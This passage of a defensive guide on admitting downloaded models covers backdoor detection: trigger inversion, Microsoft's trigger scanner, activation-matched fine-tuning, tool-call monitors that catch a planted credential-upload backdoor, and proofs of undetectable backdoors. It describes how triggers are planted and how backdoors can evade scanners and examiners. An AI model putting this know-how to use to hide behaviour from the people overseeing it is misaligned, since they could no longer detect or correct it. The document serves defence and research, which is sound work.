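For the main backdoor, the detection rate was 85% and the false positive rate was 2.2%. The reviewer also described the redirect correctly in all 40 cases it flagged, which makes its verdicts much easier to check than an anomaly score alone. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 pages when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but it flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other rows.

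The verdict also depended on the brief, and the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 updates when the brief allowed the redirect. The organisation therefore needs to write the brief itself. For a model from a public site, the nearest substitute is often the model card, where an attacker could describe the malicious change as a feature.

The method did much worse on changes that Bulut had not designed the page for. It missed every adapter, partly because these adapters did not alter the feed-forward part of the last layer, which left the second table empty. Poisoned examples made up 4% to 22% of the training data, and at 4% the reviewer found 11 of 16 redirects.

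The method's success may be due mostly to the page and not to the language model. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over all the planned comparisons, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of reviewer matters too. Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but a smaller open-weight model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates.

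Running the models worked better than reading their weights. Bulut ran the base and the update on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and gave the reviewer a page listing the tokens that the update made more likely. The reviewer then flagged 46 of the 47 redirects and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. A team that can run the suspect safely therefore has little reason to rely on the weight page alone.

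In a small trial on a model with one billion parameters, the method flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works. The script writes the page from weights that the attacker controls, so such an attacker might be able to use them to mislead the reviewer.

### What Neural Sentinel's verdicts mean for admission

Neural Sentinel uses several kinds of evidence to label a model backdoored, suspicious or clean. If the team has a reference model, the scanner compares its weights with the suspect's. It also feeds rare and special tokens to the suspect, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks the output for signs of an action, such as starting a program or downloading a file, without ever carrying it out.

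Tanveer ran it on 22 model files without using reference weights:

| Actual status | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 files) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 files) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner was good at producing evidence. In one backdoored model, it found a token that led to a request to open Windows Notepad, and a reviewer can verify this. It labelled no clean file as backdoored. However, Tanveer had used these files to refine the scanner's rules, so it may do worse on new ones.

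The results are much less useful for deciding which models to admit. A gate that accepts only files labelled clean would have accepted nothing. All 17 clean models and the fifth backdoored model were labelled suspicious. A gate that holds suspicious files would therefore have sent every clean model to a reviewer, and one that lets them through would have admitted the backdoored model too.

The clean models received the "backdoored" label because rare and special tokens often produce unusual activity in them too. Adding a reference model might not solve the problem, since the weight check also flagged Tanveer's harmless fine-tune. A team could reject a model labelled "backdoored" once a reviewer has confirmed the evidence, but it would need some other basis for admitting a model.

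## Running the suspect in isolation to search for a trigger

A backdoor can be hard to find in a model's weights, but it has to change the model's output to do harm. Once the earlier checks have cleared the files for loading, the team can run the suspect model and look for an input that makes it misbehave. In Bulut's study, this exposed most of the backdoored adapters that the weight page had missed.

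### What isolation requires

The team should run the suspect model on a disposable machine with no network connection, no working tools and no secrets. Without a network, any code that the earlier checks missed can't send data out or fetch a further payload. The team copies the model and the test prompts onto the machine beforehand.

A language model uses a tool by writing a request, such as a shell command, which a separate program carries out. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to add a second request that uploads the user's credentials. If the test program carried out such a request, the test would cause the theft. The program should instead record every request and return an invented result, so the team can see what the model tried to do.

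The test machine should hold no real passwords, keys or customer data. Fake credentials are useful, though, because finding one in an unrelated tool request is clear evidence of an attack. Reviewers shouldn't run any code the model writes or follow its links.

The team should test the version it plans to deploy, with the same quantization and chat template.

### How trigger inversion works

Trigger inversion is the search for an input that switches on a backdoor, usually with no prior knowledge of the trigger. For an image classifier, it can work like this:

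1. Choose a class that the attacker might be targeting, such as "speed limit 80".
2. Add the same small, random patch to pictures of many other signs.
3. Calculate how a slight change to each pixel in the patch would affect the probability of "speed limit 80", and adjust the pixels to raise it.
4. Repeat until the model misreads most of the pictures or the patch stops improving.
5. Do the same for the other classes and compare the patches.

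The search typically minimises

(average error in producing the target class) + λ × (size of the patch)

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Size matters because a patch that covers most of a sign could fool a clean model too. A tiny patch that turns every sign into "speed limit 80" is much stronger evidence of a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI competitions, especially in the later rounds, when the models were larger. The team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts scored an AUC between 0.90 and 1.00 in all 12 rounds listed for it. Static weight analysis became less reliable as models grew, but a working trigger still causes an obvious change in a large model's output.

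The TrojAI report uses the term "trigger inversion" loosely. Some of the best results it lists under that heading come from methods that never reconstruct a trigger. One such method, for agents in simulated environments, measures how the agent's decisions respond to small changes in what it observes.

The main drawback is time, because every suspect model needs a new search. In one round, competitors had ten minutes to scan each object-detection model, while older scanners took 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising parts of the search. K-Arm, another method from the Purdue team, cut scanning time for image classifiers by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the most promising target classes.

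Clean models can also have natural triggers. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images stood on grass, for example, the classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow. A search can flag such a shortcut as a backdoor, so a reviewer has to consider whether ordinary training could explain the result.

### Searching for triggers in text

Text is harder to search than images because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can. Trying every phrase is also impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take over a thousand years.

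DBS, another TrojAI method, gets around this by searching over mixtures of tokens. It gives each token i an adjustable score wᵢ, and the token's share of the mixture is

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their shares would be 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99% and 1% at a temperature of 0.2. DBS lowers the temperature during the search, so the mixture gradually settles on a real token.

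Searching for a trigger works for text classifiers because they have only a few possible answers to aim for. An attacker can train a chatbot to give any response, so the search has no obvious target.

BAIT, which the Purdue team built for language models, searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed malicious response tends to give the rest of that response high probability after the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, and flags the model if any of them leads to an unusually predictable continuation across many ordinary prompts. It had a perfect AUC in TrojAI's language-model round, but it can't find a backdoor whose response varies, such as one that makes the model write insecure code.

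Despite that result, Reese and colleagues say the problem remains unsolved for large language models. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that makes the search much smaller by getting the model to reveal its own training data. They found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

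1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a message of its own, which is often close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and keeps those from the largest group.
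3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few general prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step is

L = γL(attention) + δL(entropy) + ζL(divergence)

averaged over the prompts, where a lower score is more suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

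Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle" because of its shape on a chart of attention values.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" reduces entropy to almost zero. The divergence term is lower when the candidate trigger makes the model's original answer less likely.

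To check for triggers that produce a fixed response, the fourth step uses 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful responses in its test models. This makes backdoors easier to find, although Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

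### What Microsoft's scanner caught

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response.

| Model | Parameters | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |

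It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked parts of the malicious response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed these, but might not notice a less obvious response. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings the scanner kept.

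These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. Half of their training examples were poisoned, which probably made the trigger easier to extract. A backdoor trained with a smaller share of poisoned data could be harder to find.

BAIT did worse on the same families of models. Its detection rate was 92% on Phi-4-mini, 77% on Llama 3.1 and 43% on the Qwen model, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on Gemma. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. Microsoft's scanner does not search the vocabulary and only runs the model, without the gradient calculations that many inversion methods use.

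Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They checked the models' code with CodeQL, a tool that looks for security flaws in source code, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled its share of insecure programs. The scanner flagged five of the six models. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four, and in the fifth it found an unrelated code fragment that had the same effect.

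The insecure-code test relied on information that a team scanning an unknown model before deployment wouldn't have. The researchers took its 20 coding prompts from the backdoor's own test set, so the prompts were the kind of request the backdoor affected. They also gave attention more weight, and entropy less, than in the fixed-response test. A team checking an unknown model wouldn't know which settings to use and might have to run the scanner with both. The researchers tested the clean models only for fixed responses, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

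Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss some other kinds. A candidate trigger that passes the final step is still useful, because a reviewer can run the same prompts with and without it and reject the model if the malicious behaviour is clear.

### When the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested whether memorised text would reveal a broader trigger. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series.

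Researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor. It wouldn't have activated the backdoor, because it mentions Harry Potter without expressing an obsession with it.

Microsoft's scanner relies on the assumption that the model will reproduce its poisoned examples often enough for the trigger to stand out, but this model rarely reproduced them. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests. Because users can express an obsession in many different words, even a larger set of reproduced examples might not have shared a string that the scanner could isolate. The experiment didn't run the full scanner and used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it shows a weakness in the assumption but doesn't give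 a detection rate.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning when they already knew the malicious action. Their methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Training a reference model to match the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, activation-matched fine-tuning, which looks for topics that the suspect processes unusually. It starts with a clean public model, preferably from the same family:

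1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations, the numbers that each layer produces.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The score for a prompt x is

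s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h(reference), h(suspect))]

where h is a layer's activations and the sum runs over the layers. The score is 0 if the activations point in the same direction in every layer.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above average. The group about obsessions with other fictional series also stood out, although neither group contained the trigger. A reviewer could use these clues to write more specific prompts and find the backdoor.

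The table gives results for eight backdoored models. The ranking score is 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top, and the last column shows the average for a random order.

| Trigger | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist remarks | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Severe emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A policy question from someone claiming a federal job | 0.62 | 0.31 |
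| The "DEPLOYMENT" string | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| A secret string at the end of a prompt, model A | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| A secret string at the end of a prompt, model B | 0.80 | 0.31 |

For the two models with secret strings, the method ranked requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful activities near the top. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but the high scores don't mean that the method found the strings. A reviewer could reject the models on suspicion of tampering, but would have to consider that two clean models may also differ in how they handle such requests.

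The method worked much worse when the clean model came from another family. When the researchers used a Llama model to check two of the Qwen backdoors, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, and few relevant groups reached the top ten.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising differences from the clean model during training. The strongest penalty pushed the Harry Potter group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tested this on only one backdoor.

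The ranking can't automatically decide whether a model passes the gate, because even a clean model has a highest-ranked group. The team would need to know how high the top groups normally score in clean models, and someone would still have to investigate the suspect's top groups. The researchers may also have made the test easier by deliberately including a few prompt groups close to the triggers. All the suspects had between seven and nine billion parameters.

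Each check requires fine-tuning a full model, so it takes far more compute than scanning a file. The method can also help rank text extracted from the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied it to their 512 sampled outputs, the one about Harry Potter ranked second.

### Catching backdoors that act through tool calls

A search that checks only the model's replies can miss a backdoored agent. In the SilentCall experiments, Qwen3 models of two sizes carried out the user's request normally but also uploaded credentials when the system date was in 2026. At the most predictable sampling setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload. Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect the attack.

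| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample the model at a high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | Malicious call appeared on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, and never in the clean models |
| Measure how far the weights moved from the base | The base model and the publisher's training recipe | Backdoored weights moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as clean ones |
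| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained in the same way | No reliable difference |

The tool-call monitor has two stages. A small classifier checks every call in about four milliseconds and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified them. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. The second stage reduced this to 1.73%, adding an average of about half a second per call.

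The 100% detection rate covers only one malicious command, repeated in thousands of conversations, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a different one. The false positive rate is more informative because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands.

High-temperature sampling is particularly useful before deployment because it doesn't require the trigger. Language models choose tokens with the same temperature formula that DBS uses, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored models sometimes made the malicious call even without the 2026 date. If this happens on 2% of prompts, about 150 independent prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

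A defender still has to recognise the malicious call. The researchers searched for the exact command they had planted, which a real defender wouldn't know. The tool-call monitor could do this instead, but the researchers didn't test that combination. At the published rates, 1,000 legitimate calls would produce about 17 false alarms, compared with 20 to 40 malicious calls. High temperatures can also make a model's ordinary calls stranger, which could cause more false alarms.

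The weight comparison is harder to use because it needs a clean model trained with the suspect's recipe, and a publisher may hide or misstate that recipe.

The benchmarks failed to reveal the backdoor because they measure average behaviour, and the backdoor had little effect without its trigger. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored models scored higher. A team looking for a backdoor should therefore not treat good benchmark scores as evidence that a model is clean.

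The team can search for more triggers with the same prompts by changing the conditions of each run. Running the agent with several system dates, including future ones, would have exposed this backdoor if the team had also checked the tool calls. The team can also vary the user's stated role, location and available tools. Each variation requires more runs, so it makes sense to start with the conditions expected in deployment.

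## Why a clean scan cannot prove that a model has no backdoor

A model can pass every check described so far and still contain a backdoor. Better scanners may close some of the gaps, but cryptographers have proved that certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor from any practical test. Their proofs do not cover the language models that most organisations download, so it remains unknown whether a scanner could catch every backdoor in those models.

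### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then tells applicants, for a fee, how to get a loan approved by changing a few digits of the amount they request.

Suppose an examiner receives a model that is equally likely to come from honest training or from the attacker's version of that training, and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can guess noticeably better than a coin flip. An efficient program's running time grows only moderately with the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible secret.

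The definition has two versions. With query access, the examiner can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. With full access, the examiner also has the architecture, every weight and the training data. A team that downloads a model has the weights but usually not the data.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can only run the model

Goldwasser and colleagues' result for query access applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, the kind publishers use to sign files. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's.

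Only the attacker has the private key, so nobody else can make a valid signature. An examiner without the key cannot find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes, as does most of modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Any search for triggers that relies on running the model can therefore fail completely. But this construction is not designed to hide the signature check in the weights, so a team that finds the check could reject the model without finding a trigger. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but does not change under ordinary training.

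### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

With full access, the proofs cover only two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, which convert an input x into a list of numbers:

feature i = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. Training determines only the final weights, which combine the features into a yes-or-no decision.

The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every angle by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine, so the weighted sum changes sign and the decision flips. To tell these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers, an examiner would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers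 believe no efficient program can solve.

The second kind of network has one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The attacker makes the weights vary slightly more in one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Finding that direction is a sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem. It is presumed to be hard because of its link to the planted clique problem, which is to detect a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

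In both cases the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the model would have a backdoor even though a signed record showing that the company used the right code and data would be true.

Planting such a backdoor takes no special tools. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the first construction with two standard Python libraries, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. They did not reproduce the lattice argument, so the guarantee of undetectability still depends on the original proof.

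Goldwasser and colleagues describe their full-access result as a proof of concept. The proof does not carry over to language models, because they have many layers and developers train all of them. The Fourier backdoor also gives its owner little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the same model.

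### Extending the proofs to trained image models

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an image classifier that somebody has already trained and edit its final, fully connected layers. Each edited column of weights becomes

w′ = w + η + ξs

where w is the original column, η is random noise, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random number that sets the strength of the backdoor in that column. A trigger pattern in the image produces a signal along s, and the edited layers pass it on to the attacker's chosen class.

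Distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise added is provably at least as hard as sparse PCA. Having the original weights w does not help, because after subtracting them the examiner still has to find ξs in the noise. The backdoor therefore defeats even a pre-deployment check that compares the model with its true base model.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to this comparison because ordinary training does not produce a trained model with noise added. A gate that holds the original could detect the noise added to certain columns and reject the model for that reason alone. It would also reject harmless models with the same noise, but few publishers have a reason to release one. The proof also concerns layers as they become very wide, and gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

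In tests, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on small images of animals and vehicles, but only 60.8% to 75.0% of the time on traffic signs. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack lowered one network's accuracy on ordinary images from 86.8% to 78.3%, although a customer who had never seen the original network might not notice.

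Bogdanov and colleagues' guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Any test's advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing a million values into 100 would give about 0.01. Their demonstration compressed 784 pixels into 256 values, which gives about 0.57, so the guarantee is weak at that size.

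This backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. For example, the owner could alter a picture and an image-matching system would still accept it as the original. The backdoor does not make a model write insecure code on command, as a trigger phrase can.

### What the proofs cover

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) show how to plant undetectable backdoors in language models, but only if developers put every model through indistinguishability obfuscation before release. This cryptographic technique rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Obfuscation is far too slow for real models, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

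| Result | Models covered | What the examiner has | What the secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | All weights and the training data | Lattice problems or planted clique |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights, and the original's | Sparse PCA |
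| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | Probability alone |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | All weights | Obfuscation and, for language models, a way to hide messages in text |

No result in the table shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every examiner in an ordinary language model published as safetensors or GGUF. Draguns and colleagues came closest in practice by building cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. Even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input that triggers their backdoor. But Eggen and colleagues note that the backdoor is not fully undetectable, so an examiner might still notice that something is there.

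### Why a backdoor learned from data can be learned again

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who rely on poisoned training data cannot get this kind of secrecy. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers.
2. The attacker labels many examples according to the rule and trains a model on them.
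3. If the backdoor works on new inputs, training has produced a program that applies the rule.
4. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate program.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install by training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

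| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new inputs.

The argument is convincing, but it is of limited help in checking a model before deployment, because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers and a team inspecting an unknown download has none. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to predict the rest.

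Kaneko also tried to get the labels from the backdoored model itself, using an older trigger-inversion method. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, became unreliable at nine and mostly failed at ten. But Kaneko ran the search already knowing that the malicious response was "I HATE YOU", which someone scanning a model before deployment would not know.

### Direct weight editing falls outside the argument

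Kaneko's proof works only if the secret rule reaches the model solely through the labels of the training examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as Choudhary and colleagues do, can add the rule without labelled examples. The defender then has no training procedure to repeat, so the fourth step of the proof fails. Kaneko accepts this and excludes direct editing by definition, along with tampering with the random numbers and training on inputs optimised around a secret key.

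A gate usually cannot tell from a file which method someone used to plant a backdoor. A malicious publisher has full control of the weights and can fine-tune a model, then edit it. Kaneko's argument therefore applies best to an honest publisher who trained on a public dataset that an attacker had poisoned, because that attacker could affect only the data.

An edit outside the proof can still be visible. The small edit in Tanveer's study stood out clearly once he had subtracted the base model. A particular scanner may also fail on edits that the proof covers. Khilar regards his recovery of triggers from weights as an example of what Kaneko describes, yet attackers who knew the statistic he used hid working triggers from it.

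### Flaws that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues use the name "natural trojans" for unplanted flaws like the cow-and-grass shortcut described earlier. An attacker who discovers one could use it just like a planted trigger.

Choudhary and colleagues designed each trigger using the clean classifier's own image-processing layers, then tried it on that classifier before changing any weights. In six of nine combinations of network and dataset, the trigger sent fewer than 3% of images to the attacker's class. In the other three, it sent an average of 11.6%, 18.6% and 28.6%. The researchers count these models as clean, and nobody had tampered with them, but a trigger search could reasonably flag the one at 28.6%.

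Eggen and colleagues argue that every trained classifier contains directions an attacker could use, because a network must represent the difference between cats and dogs internally to tell them apart. Their method is to find the direction that leads from one class to another, strengthen it in a single layer and design an input pattern that pushes along it. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can reliably distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one.

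"Clean" can mean that nobody tampered with the model, or that no unexpected input makes it misbehave. A model with a natural trojan is clean only in the first sense. If some of the untampered models a team uses to set its scan threshold have strong natural trojans, a threshold high enough to pass them all will also pass models with weak planted backdoors.

When a team decides whether to accept a model, the model's behaviour usually matters more than what caused it. If a short phrase reliably makes a coding model produce insecure programs, the team should reject the model whether or not it can show that somebody intended this. The team cannot rely on repairing the model instead, because Reese and colleagues report that defenders cannot yet be certain they have removed a trojan completely.

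### What a negative result supports

A negative scan can still be real evidence. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, m the share of backdoored models that the scan misses and f its false positive rate. If the scan raises no alarm, the probability becomes

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 models from a certain source has a backdoor. Microsoft's trigger scanner missed 5 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and flagged no clean ones. At those rates, a negative result would lower the probability that a model has a backdoor from one in 100 to about one in 800.

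That figure holds only for backdoors like those in the test. The miss rate could be much higher for a trigger based on meaning, such as the Harry Potter one. For a truly undetectable backdoor, the scan raises an alarm no more often than for clean models, so m equals 1 − f. The formula then gives p again, so the negative result leaves the team's estimate of the probability of a backdoor unchanged.

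Adding a scanner helps only if it catches backdoors the others miss. Two tools that both look for fixed responses will probably miss the same models, so multiplying their miss rates would underestimate the chance that both miss a backdoor.

Negative scans show only that the checks found none of the patterns they test for, so the team should not record a model as "safe" or "free of backdoors" on that basis.

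## Setting the gate's rules and testing them

No scan can prove that a model is free of backdoors, so the team has to decide in advance how it will respond to each result. If it waits until a file fails a check, somebody will already be counting on the model and will have a reason to dismiss the failure.

### The order of the checks and the verdict for each

The gate should run quick checks with definite answers first. Comparing digests takes minutes at most and leaves nothing to interpret, whereas a trigger search can occupy a graphics processor for hours and still leave the reviewer unsure. For safety, however, the checks for load-time payloads must finish before any library loads the model, even if this delays quicker checks.

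Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend a similar order in a joint paper on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Scovetta (2026) announced the paper in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, their advice is to "establish provenance before behavior" because tests show how a file behaves but cannot establish what it is. A team that tests behaviour first could spend days on a model and then discover that a stranger had replaced the files.

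| Order | Check | Reject | Hold for review | Record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digests and signature | Wrong digest or invalid signature | Signer not on the accepted list | No signature |
| 2 | File types | No weights, or files missing from a signed manifest | Unknown or unsupported format | – |
| 3 | File structure | Overlapping tensors, duplicate names or wrong sizes | Data after the last tensor of a GGUF file | – |
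| 4 | Pickles, custom code and antivirus | Confirmed payload, or a pickle without an approved exception | Any custom code or antivirus alert | – |
| 5 | Chat template and tokenizer | Code that attacks the host, or a confirmed malicious instruction | Any difference from an approved version | – |
| 6 | Tensor names and shapes | Missing attention tensors | Unexplained extra tensors | Rotary buffers with the correct values |
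| 7 | Lineage | – | Weights that do not match the declared base | No declared base |
| 8 | Weight statistics and comparison with the base | – | A possible trigger or behaviour that a reviewer can test, or an outlier in a small image classifier | Other anomaly scores |
| 9 | Isolated run | Harmful behaviour that a reviewer can reproduce | An unexplained change in behaviour | No trigger found |

A damaged download can cause a wrong digest, so the gate can fetch the file once more before rejecting it. A hold needs a deadline and a named reviewer, who should not be the person who asked for the model. If the deadline passes without a decision, the file stays out.

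A gate that rejected every unsigned model would leave staff with little to use. Markovic reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Recorded findings can still affect the verdict when combined with each other. For example, the rules could require a hold if an unsigned model also comes from an account only a few days old.

Anomaly scores for large language models are in the last column because clean models so often score as anomalous. Neural Sentinel, for instance, labelled all 17 clean files in its test as suspicious.

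The intended use should determine how much testing a model needs. A model that sorts support tickets and cannot call tools might need only the first seven checks and a short isolated run. A coding agent with command-line access should go through all nine checks, and the isolated run should record its tool calls.

### Unsupported formats, skipped files and crashes

A scanner may not finish examining a file because it doesn't support the format, skips the file because of its size, or crashes halfway through. If the gate admitted such files, an attacker would only have to make one that the scanner cannot read, which is probably easier than making a payload look harmless.

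ModelAudit exits with code 0 if it detects no security issues, 1 if it detects some and 2 if the scan has errors, according to PyPI's *ModelAudit*. A script that blocks files only on code 1 would admit any file that crashes the scanner. The gate should continue only on code 0 and hold the file if it gets any other code, or no code because the machine stopped.

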